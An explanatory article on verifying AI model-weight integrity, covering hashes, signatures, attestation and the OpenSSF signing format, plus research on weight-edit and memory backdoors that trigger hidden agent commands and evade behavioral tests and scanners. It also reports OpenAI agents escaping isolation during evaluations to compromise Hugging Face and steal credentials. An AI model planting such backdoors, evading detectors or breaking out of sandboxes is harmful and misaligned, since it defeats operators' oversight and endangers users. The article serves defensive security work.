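# Verifying the integrity of model weights across serving fleets

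## How model weights reach a serving node, and where they can be changed

A machine-learning model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. To put a model into service, an operator saves the weights in files, copies the files to many servers and loads them into the memory of accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do the model's arithmetic. The servers that run a model for users form a serving fleet, and each server is a serving node. Verifying the integrity of the weights means confirming that every node runs the model its owner approved, unaltered by tampering or accidental corruption.

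Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that, for AI systems, integrity gets less attention than confidentiality (keeping secrets) or availability (keeping a system running). An outage immediately costs a provider revenue, and the research institute RAND has published a framework of threats and defenses for weight theft, but there is no equivalent framework for integrity. The size of the weight files also makes integrity harder to protect. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters (here, individual weights). At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill two terabytes, and each group of accelerators that serves the model needs its own copy.

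### From the last checkpoint to the accelerator

Training produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, which other people usually work on before anyone serves it. When Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, it described a typical chain in which one team trains a large general model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams may belong to different companies, and they pass the model along through a hub, a repository for storing models. At each handover, an insider or an intruder in the internal network can alter the weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider attack at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged the company's internal models.

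The operator then converts the weights for serving by changing the file format, splitting them among several accelerators and often quantizing them (storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory). Quantization changes practically every byte, so even a legitimate copy no longer matches the training checkpoint. The reference weights (the approved copy against which all others are checked) therefore have to be the converted files. This makes the conversion program an attractive target, because whoever controls it can alter the model at the one step where everybody expects the bytes to change. Public hubs have a similar problem, since the checkpoint people download is often a quantized, fine-tuned or merged version of the original release, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues observe in *Lazare, veni foras*. Their attack, Lazarus, hides a backdoor (behavior that appears only on a chosen trigger)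 by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons.

One defense at this stage is to run the conversion on two separately controlled machines and compare the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this for compiled programs. The method works for weights only if the conversion is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same bytes.

The converted files go into a registry, the store from which production servers fetch approved models. Promoting a model from training or testing into production often takes little more than writing a file to the registry or changing a pointer to one. In that case, anyone with write access can swap the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker that access, and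 that models developed in-house are exposed along with downloaded ones. For public releases, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds two possible attackers: a malicious maintainer and someone who intercepts the files between a mirror site and the user.

Encrypting the stored weights offers little protection if an attacker compromises the model owner's cloud administrator account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a scenario in which such an attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, edits one access policy and decrypts them. Their concern is theft, but the attacker could also encrypt a tampered model under the same key and put it in the bucket.

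A large operator then copies the files to storage in each region where it has servers. Each copy is a separate target, and a bad copy affects only the nodes that load from it. Users in one region could get a different model from everyone else while tests run elsewhere pass. A region can also lag and keep serving a version the operator has withdrawn.

The files travel from regional storage to the node's local disk, where many operators keep them so that a restart needs no new download. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same rights, can edit them there long after the download passed its check. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model includes tampering on the user's own storage, interception in transit and compromise of the hub. Disks, cables and memory chips also corrupt data by chance. Microsoft notes in an announcement of research on backdoor detection that benign failures could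 also leave a model that appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions.

At startup, a loader program reads the files into host memory (the server's main memory), often rearranges them, and copies them to the accelerator. The operating system can read and write all of ordinary host memory, and so can the hypervisor, the layer that lets one physical machine run several virtual ones. On rented machines the hypervisor belongs to the cloud company, so a malicious or compromised host can change weights between disk and accelerator. Some systems bypass host memory. Gan and Ghodsi point to GPUDirect, a family of NVIDIA technologies that moves data from storage straight into GPU memory, and a check that runs on the main processor does not cover data loaded this way.

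The weights are finally loaded into accelerator memory, where they may stay for weeks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), a paper from Intel, lists attackers who can reach system or GPU memory and modify the weights after the initial verification. Stray faults can also flip bits in memory, and attackers can cause such flips deliberately through Rowhammer, which involves rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighboring memory rows. Error-correcting code (ECC) reduces this risk by storing extra bits that let memory hardware repair or detect a limited number of flips.

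### Hashes, trees and signatures

Nearly every check on this path relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a two-terabyte model, and in practice any change to the input changes the digest. To replace an approved file unnoticed, an attacker must find a different file with the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-256.

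A good hash function is also collision resistant, meaning nobody can find any two inputs that share a digest. This stronger property matters when the attacker wrote the approved file. Without it, an insider could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one approved, and swap in the harmful one later.

SHA-256 processes its input block by block, and each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up hashing a single file. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest rate and the same precision, hashing a trillion parameters would take about four and a half hours.

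A Merkle tree removes the bottleneck. Split a file into four blocks, A, B, C and D, write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, and compute:

- four leaf digests: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- two middle digests: e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d)
- one root digest: r = H(e ‖ f)

The leaves do not depend on one another, so thousands of GPU threads can compute them at once. The root commits to the whole file, since a change in block C changes c, then f, then r. The tree also lets a verifier check one block without reading the rest. A node that trusts only r can receive block C, along with d and e, from untrusted storage. The node computes H(C), joins it with d and hashes to get f, joins e with f and hashes again, and accepts the block only if the result equals r. False values of d or e would not help an attacker, because reaching r with them would again require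 a collision. The number of extra digests grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. A two-terabyte file in two-megabyte blocks has about a million blocks, and checking any one takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

These checks work only if the verifier has the right digest to compare against. Operators usually keep digests in a manifest, a list of a model's files and their digests. If the manifest is stored in the same bucket as the weights, an attacker with write access to the bucket can replace both, and every comparison will succeed.

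A digital signature solves that problem. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the manifest's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced that value for exactly that digest. The attacker can still replace the files but cannot sign the new manifest. Google recommends verification whenever a model enters a hub, goes into an application or is used in another training run, and says this assumes that the training infrastructure itself is trustworthy.

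Signature checks can be defeated. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes the theft of signing keys and the compromise of a certificate authority, the body that certifies who owns each key. With a fraudulent certificate, an attacker can pass off their own key as the developer's. A checkpoint that the developer withdrew last month also still has a valid signature, so a verifier needs to check that a model is current as well as signed.

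### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A machine still has to check digests and signatures, and a compromised machine can skip the check and report success. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this in hardware with an isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a TEE as having memory that even the operating system kernel cannot reach, debugging features that are turned off, and hardware that can produce a signed proof of the code that is running. The usual threat model assumes the attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

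The proof depends on a launch measurement, the digest of firmware, kernel and settings that the hardware records when a protected machine starts. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in servers, keeps this record in a register that software can extend but cannot set directly. For each component with digest m, the chip replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ m), where H is a cryptographic hash function. The final value depends on every component and their order, so a modified kernel cannot restore the expected value by adding more entries.

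Remote attestation lets another machine, the verifier, check the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old answer. The hardware signs the measurement and this number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer or cloud provider. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the verifier is a key-management service. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass, so a machine running the wrong software cannot read them. The service also encrypts this key so that only the attested TEE can open it.

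Attestation identifies a program by its bytes but doesn't show that those bytes are good. If an attacker controls the build environment, verifiers will expect the malicious program's measurement. The root of trust is also a single point of failure, since a leaked hardware key would let an attacker forge attestation documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the TEE to be a generic loader that works for many models. This is sensible engineering, but the launch measurement alone then doesn't identify which model was loaded.

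### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the interval between verifying data and using it, in which the data can change. Security researchers call it TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". In the simplest case, a loader hashes a file on disk, confirms that the digest matches the expected one, and then opens the file again to load it. An attacker who controls the disk can return the approved file on the first read and a different file on the second.

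If the loader reads the weights once and hashes the same bytes it sends to the accelerator, an attacker cannot change the file between a read for hashing and a second read for loading. The bytes still pass through host memory, where they can be changed after they are hashed and before the copy to the accelerator finishes. Gan and Ghodsi compute the hash on the GPU after the copy, so their threat model covers tampering at any point before the weights are in GPU memory, but not afterwards. If a model stays loaded for three weeks, even a perfect check at startup leaves a gap of three weeks. An operator can shorten that gap by repeating the check at intervals, but cannot eliminate it that way.

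### Four questions, and who asks them

People who ask whether a deployed model is "verified" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

A digest and a signature show that a weight file is the approved one, unless the signing key has been stolen. Checking the file on disk does not show whether the same weights are in memory now. That requires checking memory, and the result becomes less reliable as time passes after each check.

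Hashing cannot show whether the approved file was sound. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model, after which users could bypass the model's safety guardrails. Every server running R1 could still have matched its reference digest. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Behavioral tests can provide evidence of soundness but cannot replace the digest. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

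A node can hold the correct weights and still give wrong answers because of a software bug, a wrong setting or a defective chip. Checking whether it computes correctly requires evidence about the computation or its outputs.

The difficulty of these questions depends on who is asking. An operator checking its own fleet has the reference weights and administrator rights on every node. Its adversaries are insiders, intruders and faults. Reports from its own monitoring software are some evidence, provided that an insider who changes the weights does not also control the monitoring.

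A customer who does not trust the operator has much less evidence to work with. The operator might serve a cheaper quantized version of the model, and its software could falsely report that the original is running. The customer needs evidence that the operator cannot forge, such as a hardware attestation signed with a key the operator does not control, or evidence from the model's outputs. If the weights are secret, the customer also cannot compute the reference digest, and a digest of unknown weights is informative only if someone the customer trusts has examined that model.

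Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement in which a developer deploys its model on a cloud company's machines. The developer has the reference weights but, like a customer, does not control the hardware.

### Known incidents

As of 4 December 2026, general searches of the public record turn up no confirmed case of tampered weights reaching a major provider's production fleet, though they could have missed a lesser-known one.

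The closest event to an attack on stored weights is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. OpenAI later reported that its agents had broken out of isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The agents stole cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters, which is about the access that an attack on stored weights would need. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified its container images and published packages as clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the intruders could have had write access even if no unauthorized package shipped.

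Malicious model files are common by comparison, but most known cases involve files that run hostile code when someone opens them, and their weights may be untouched. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months, and the studies behind such counts concern this kind of file. A researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, discussing the same unsafe file format, told Dark Reading's *Open Source AI Models* that he had seen several organizations compromised through machine learning models. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not observed attackers using weight edits of the Lazarus kind.

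It is debatable how reassuring this record is. Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to disclose it. An operator that never compares the weights in its accelerators with a reference copy would also be unlikely to notice a change that its ordinary tests missed.

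## Lazarus: small weight edits that pass behavioral tests

In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft showed that someone who can write to a checkpoint can take control of an AI agent by changing a tiny part of the model's weights. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it writes can run commands, edit files or send data. Zeng and colleagues worked mainly with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with eight billion parameters, and edited seven neurons in a layer of more than 12,000. A neuron is a small unit that uses its own weights to turn its input into one number. The researchers picked neurons that barely affect the model's ordinary output and revived them, hence the name Lazarus.

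The attack requires no retraining and no control over the agent's instructions or its harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The planted command can be short because it only has to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker then has whatever access the agent has, including any passwords and keys it can read, so a bigger edit would add little.

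TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which the researchers asked an agent running on an edited Nemotron-Terminal-8B to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model told the terminal to download and run an outside script. TechRadar reports ten edited neurons in this run, against seven in the paper's measured experiments.

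Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5. According to TechRadar, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, had asked it to investigate whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it. The team then spent months testing the idea and developing defenses.

### How often the backdoor fires, and what benchmarks show

Zeng and colleagues measured the attack on recorded agent sessions. They gave the edited model a session containing the trigger and checked whether it predicted every token (a word or piece of a word) of the planted command, which printed a harmless marker. With an edit fitted on 23 example sessions, Nemotron-Terminal-8B predicted the full command in 98.8% of 1,009 sessions with the trigger and in none of 2,169 sessions without it.

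Other models were harder to control. With six neurons edited, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba, produced the command in 51% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Success also depends on the harness, since each one expects commands in its own format. When the researchers fitted a single edit of the Qwen model to work across many formats, it succeeded 75% of the time with one harness, 26% with another and 40% with a third whose format it had never seen. Success rates on recorded sessions may also differ from those of agents acting freely, which the researchers leave to future work.

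They then ran ordinary benchmarks, without the trigger, on the original Qwen3.6-27B and two edited versions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents working in a terminal, the original model completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model was correct in 65.8% of attempts and the edited versions in 65.4% and 65.8%.

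Two runs of the same model, with one attempt at each task, could easily differ by four tasks out of 88 by chance. There is weak evidence that the edits reduced performance, because neither edited version ever beat the original across five benchmark scores. But someone who downloads only the edited copy, without the original's scores, would see only an unremarkable 42% completion rate.

### Other implanted backdoors

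Hiding a change from benchmarks predates agents. In 2023 the company Mithril Security published a demonstration called PoisonGPT. According to Zeng and colleagues, the researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to assert one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The worst it could do was misinform a reader, whereas an agent with the same kind of edit can run commands.

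Attackers can also plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of a model's internals. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide one in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the company ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the model leaked a project's credentials when it encountered the trigger. The researchers wrote that if a company deployed a model with such a backdoor, "almost nothing you run today would notice". In a separate experiment described by Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an open-weight model reliably write code with a serious security hole, using ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100.

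A backdoor can also be hidden in the memory system of some newer models, which store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables and use small gating components to control how strongly each retrieved value affects the computation. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu, placed a backdoor in this system without changing any other weights. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, this meant modifying 0.019% of the parameters. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 64.0% of those in AdvBench, two standard test collections. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%.

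To test whether the memory carried the backdoor, the researchers repeated the attack on a small model with 14.2 million parameters, where it succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates reduced that rate to at most 0.32%.

BadEngram matters for integrity checks because a developer can keep the memory tables apart from the other weights, in host memory or cheaper storage, and distribute them separately. A check against a manifest that lists only the main weight files would then miss a backdoor in the tables. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores its memory parameters in the ordinary checkpoint files, so tampering with them would change a digest over all those files. Fogel and colleagues supply a verifier that detects this tampering before a model loads, though they do not study how an attacker might get past such a check.

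### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of possible triggers is

(10^5)^5 = 10^25.

A tester trying a million of these triggers every second would need about 320 billion years to try them all. Real triggers can also be longer or depend on where in a session the text appears.

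This count overstates the difficulty in some cases, because backdoors often respond to inexact triggers. Microsoft studied backdoored models for a detection tool it released in February 2026 and found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger could still activate them, The Hacker News reported. If any three of the five tokens in the right positions were enough, a random five-token string would activate the backdoor about once in 10^14 tries. At a million tries a second, that takes about three years, which is far less than 320 billion years but still too long for someone approving a model this week.

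A tester can also guess the trigger. It makes sense to try dates, error messages and company names first, because a trigger that never occurs in real use is useless to an attacker who can't put it in front of the agent. In the paper's opening example, the trigger is the date 2027-01-01 appearing in the terminal. Tests run in 2026 with the correct date would never set it off, but a tester who moved the clock forward would find it in one run. Guessing finds only the triggers a tester thinks of, and the tester can't tell how many remain.

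Running more ordinary tests doesn't fix this. If 10,000 sessions drawn at random from normal use produce no bad behavior, a tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such sessions. This limit is useful for accidental faults but much less useful for sabotage, because an attacker can choose a trigger that is absent from today's normal use and will appear later.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

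Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testers cannot detect some backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The proofs rely on two sets of assumptions.

In one setting, the tester can send inputs to the model and read the outputs but cannot look inside. The attacker can turn any classifier into a backdoored version with a secret key, which lets the attacker slightly alter any input to get the answer they want. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the two versions differ, even if the tester can also query the original. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the key, which covers anything that people could practically run. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, since finding such an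 input would amount to forging a signature.

In the other setting, the tester has the full description of the model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer can still produce a backdoored model that no efficient test distinguishes from a clean one. This result is much narrower, covering only models trained with a method called random Fourier features and a simple type of network with one hidden layer of random weights. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including one related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption.

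The theorem therefore rules out a behavioral test that catches every backdoor, at least when attackers build their backdoors this carefully. It leaves open whether someone who can read the weights of a large language model could always find a backdoor in it, because the stronger proof does not extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The proof also concerns testers who have no trustworthy original to compare the weights with. A backdoor added to an existing checkpoint still changes its digest, even if the outputs don't reveal it. A backdoor planted by the original trainer is worse because no clean original exists.

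Lazarus falls far short of this cryptographic ideal. Its triggers are ordinary text that a tester could find by chance, and its edits leave traces in the weights.

### Looking for the edit without the original

Zeng and colleagues tested how well AI agents could find these marks. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones from public sources and gave them, one at a time, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. It had no reference weights and no hints about the trigger, the planted command or the location of the edit. It could judge the checkpoint edited or clean, or say that it could not tell.

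They also built a conventional detector using the AI analysis's findings and their knowledge of their own attack. It takes five measurements of how unusual a neuron's weights look compared with those of other neurons in its layer, and combines them into one probability. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints flagged | Edited checkpoints called clean | Clean checkpoints flagged | No decision |
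|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 31 edited, 102 clean |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 3 edited, 5 clean |
| Five-measurement detector | 32 of 35 | 3 | 3 of 31 | none |

Opus 5.5, one of the two AI auditors, cleared 47 edited checkpoints, about two in five, so its approval is weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean. Astra, the other auditor, cleared no checkpoints. It answered "cannot tell" for nearly all the clean checkpoints and 31 edited ones, so operators cannot use it to approve a model. A report of an edit from either auditor is much stronger evidence, since together they wrongly flagged only three clean checkpoints in 206 audits.

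The detector's 91% detection rate looks better, but it may be inflated because the researchers split the 114 edited checkpoints individually between training and test sets. All 114 are variations on three base models and two types of trigger, so the detector trained on close relatives of the models it was tested on. The false-alarm rate is based on three errors in 31 checkpoints, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

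Even a false-positive rate of about 10% would be a problem on a public hub. If one checkpoint in 10,000 carries a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 checkpoints would probably catch it but would also flag about 970 clean ones. Somebody would have to investigate every alarm, and fewer than one in 900 would be real. The same detector could be practical for a company that approves five models a year.

Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits "does not establish reliable detection against an attacker designing around the scanner". He also complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-positive rates, though the paper does. His point about adaptive attackers is still valid, because Zeng and colleagues tested the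 detector only on edits of the type they had built themselves and list tests on other types as future work.

### What Microsoft's scanner detects and misses

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner for model poisoning, in which an attacker plants hidden behavior during training. Poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to avoid searching through all possible triggers.

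According to The Hacker News, it works in three steps. It first prompts the model to reproduce memorized text. It then extracts the fragments that stand out, which may include the trigger. Finally, it scores each fragment and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The scores are based on how the model responds when the fragment is in its input. In a backdoored model, a real trigger draws attention away from the rest of the prompt, in a pattern the researchers call a "double triangle", and makes the output far less random. The score also depends on whether approximate versions of the fragment set off the same behavior.

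*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the accompanying paper, illustrates the work involved with an experiment in which researchers backdoored 12 copies of the small model Phi-4-mini-instruct, using four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds for each. They sampled text from every copy with 510 decoding strategies (ways of choosing the next token) and compared the 6,120 outputs with the training data to see which examples had leaked.

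The scanner needs the model files, so customers who reach a closed model over the internet cannot use it. It needs no further training and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it has more difficulty detecting a backdoor that makes an agent write subtly insecure code in a different way each time. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *أبواب خلفية خفية قد تُحوّل نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "عملاء نائمين"* adds that the tool does not yet handle multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text.

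The scanner probably also misses direct weight edits. A Lazarus edit involves no poisoned training run and changes only a few of the model's neurons, so the scanner's first step may find little memorized text to extract. The Hacker News names Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi as the scanner's developers. Both also worked on Lazarus, which proposes defenses based on inspecting and comparing weights.

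### Comparing a checkpoint with its base

An auditor who has the original weights can subtract them from the weights being checked, and doesn't have to judge whether a neuron looks strange. If the two files should be identical, comparing their digests is enough. Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

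Detecting an edit by comparing files is harder when the files are supposed to differ, such as a base model and its fine-tuned or quantized version. Microsoft advises looking at the pattern of the differences, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implanted edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

A simple way to do this is to take each neuron's weight vector in the base, w, and the corresponding vector in the new checkpoint, w′, and compute the relative change:

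change = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. In an ordinary fine-tune, the values might spread around 1% for thousands of neurons. A Lazarus edit alone produces large values for the edited neurons and zero for all others. If someone also fine-tunes the model, the edited neurons should still have noticeably larger values than the rest.

The simplest form of quantization allows an even sharper test. It rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s. If the grid covers the full range of the weights, rounding moves no weight by more than s/2, so any larger difference has another cause. But many quantization methods also adjust the weights to compensate for rounding errors, so an auditor has to know which method the publisher used or repeat the conversion.

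The pattern of differences will not expose every backdoor. ProjectDiscovery used a dataset and a GPU, which suggests training, and training spreads its changes out as a legitimate fine-tune does. Comparing that model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would reveal the fine-tuning, which its publisher might openly admit, but not what the model was trained to do. BadEngram would be more conspicuous because it changes only six tensors (arrays of weights) in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and leaves the rest identical. But a publisher could claim to have trained only that part of the model, and people do fine-tune parts of models for good reasons.

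The comparison also requires the right base model, and a publisher may name the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* computes a fingerprint for each model from its configuration, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and features of its weights, then scores how likely two models are to share an origin. A high score supports the publisher's claim about the base but does not rule out a backdoor, since a model with seven altered neurons is still clearly related to the original.

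A developer checking its own model has no published base to compare against, but it can use earlier checkpoints. Microsoft Threat Intelligence recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. The comparison is most informative for steps that should change the weights little or not at all, such as copying a finished model into a registry. Nearly every weight changes between two checkpoints from the middle of training, so a small edit is harder to detect.

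### Provenance before behavior

Neither tests nor scans can clear a model by themselves, so it makes sense to first establish where the file came from. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, published in October 2026, advises companies that run open-weight models to "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reports. Under the guidance, companies should check the developer's signature on the file before testing what the model does, and should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

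Every safety evaluation, benchmark score and outside audit is evidence about one particular set of weights. If a company can show that its copy has the same digest as the published model, all the evidence about that model applies to the copy too. If it cannot, the published evidence may describe a different model, and the company is left with its own tests. NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) dates to 1 December 2026, packages risk definitions, evaluations and further training to reduce risks. People can rely on the results from such a suite only if they can confirm that they hold the same model that was tested.

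Checking provenance would have stopped PoisonGPT, because an operator who required a signature from GPT-J-6B's developer would have rejected the edited copy without needing to know which fact had been changed. A signature check would also catch a Lazarus edit made after signing, whether on a mirror site or in a company's storage. Signature formats for this purpose already exist, including one from the Open Source Security Foundation. Microsoft is applying similar ideas to Foundry, its platform for hosting models. The Russian report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) says that Foundry's defenses include checking where models come from, scanning containers and admitting only trusted publishers, and that Microsoft is also working on signatures and automated weight analysis.

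Provenance protects a model only after someone signs it. Suppose a developer trains and evaluates a model on Monday, an insider edits seven neurons on Tuesday to add a backdoor, and the release team signs the files on Wednesday. The signature is valid, every server in the fleet matches the reference, and every check between the registry and the accelerator passes. Those checks only confirm that the edited weights arrive unchanged, with the backdoor intact. Customers who compare their copies with the official release will find no difference, because the official release contains the edit.

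The developer could catch this by computing a digest when the training job writes the checkpoint and tying the evaluation results to that digest. The edited file would then not match the one that passed Monday's tests. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests that record a model's origin, its relation to earlier versions and each later round of fine-tuning. An auditor could then compare the weights before and after each recorded step and check whether the differences fit the step's purpose. Signing early forces an insider to act earlier, but it cannot help if the insider corrupted the training data. A clean comparison before quantization also doesn't show that the quantized file is safe, since some backdoors become active only after conversion.

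A signature also identifies the signer, but the verifier still has to decide whether to trust that signer. ProjectDiscovery could have signed its backdoored Qwen model with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. An operator who accepts any valid signature has almost no protection against a malicious publisher. Accepting only Alibaba's signature would block the backdoored model, but it would also block every honest third-party fine-tune of Qwen. To use one of those fine-tunes, the operator has to trust the third party, compare the model with Alibaba's original, or do both.

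Microsoft also recommends limiting what an agent can do in case a backdoor goes undetected. It advises operators to run commands written by agents in isolated sandboxes, restrict outbound network traffic and require a person to approve commands with serious consequences. These restrictions would stop the planted command in the Lazarus demonstration even if nobody found the edit, because the command has to download a script from the attacker's server and fails if the sandbox cannot reach that server.

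## The OpenSSF model signing specification

A company can check a developer's signature only if the developer signs in a format that the company's tools can read. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software, publishes one for models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The format comes from a signing library developed over about a year, in work led by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the library's first stable version in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned its file format into a specification that other programs can implement, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They also credit contributors at Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

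The library belongs to Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that builds tools for signing software. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the release of 10 October 2025, which was still the newest in May 2026. Since its first release, the library has gained support for BLAKE3, a hash function that can use many processor cores at once. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes a preview build that adds a command to print one digest for a whole model and support for signing models packaged as container images. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates that build to 27 April 2026. Sigstore still labels its own package "alpha", although it promises a stable interface in the documentation.

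### One manifest for the whole model

A model release is a folder that holds the weights, usually in several files, along with a configuration file, a tokenizer and often a chat template, which arranges instructions and user messages into the single text the model reads. Signing each file separately would let someone combine a signed tokenizer from one release with signed weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the folder as one block of data prevents this, but then checking any part requires fetching the whole folder.

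OMS signs a manifest that lists the hash of each file in the model folder. Any change to a file still invalidates the signature, but the publisher only has to hash that file again and sign a new manifest, which is a few kilobytes long for most models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) argues that older methods are wasteful because a small change to one file forces the publisher to sign everything again. The manifest saves less work than this suggests, since the publisher still needs a new signature after every change.

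The signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. A Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) wraps the statement and holds its signature. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. The signer has to write the manifest in a canonical form because the signature covers exact bytes, and even an extra space would invalidate it.

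This signature file is detached, meaning it is stored beside the model and doesn't change the model's own files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends OMS. It explains that putting the signature inside the model would require changes to every model format, and new formats keep appearing. It also judges that heavier envelopes, such as PKCS#7, add features and complexity that signing a model doesn't need.

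The paper also suggests computing a root digest over the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the model by one value. With four files whose digests are d₁ to d₄, in an order fixed by their names, a simple version is

r = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃ ‖ d₄),

in the same notation as the earlier Merkle tree. This tree has a single level, so someone who knows only r needs the other three digests to check one file.

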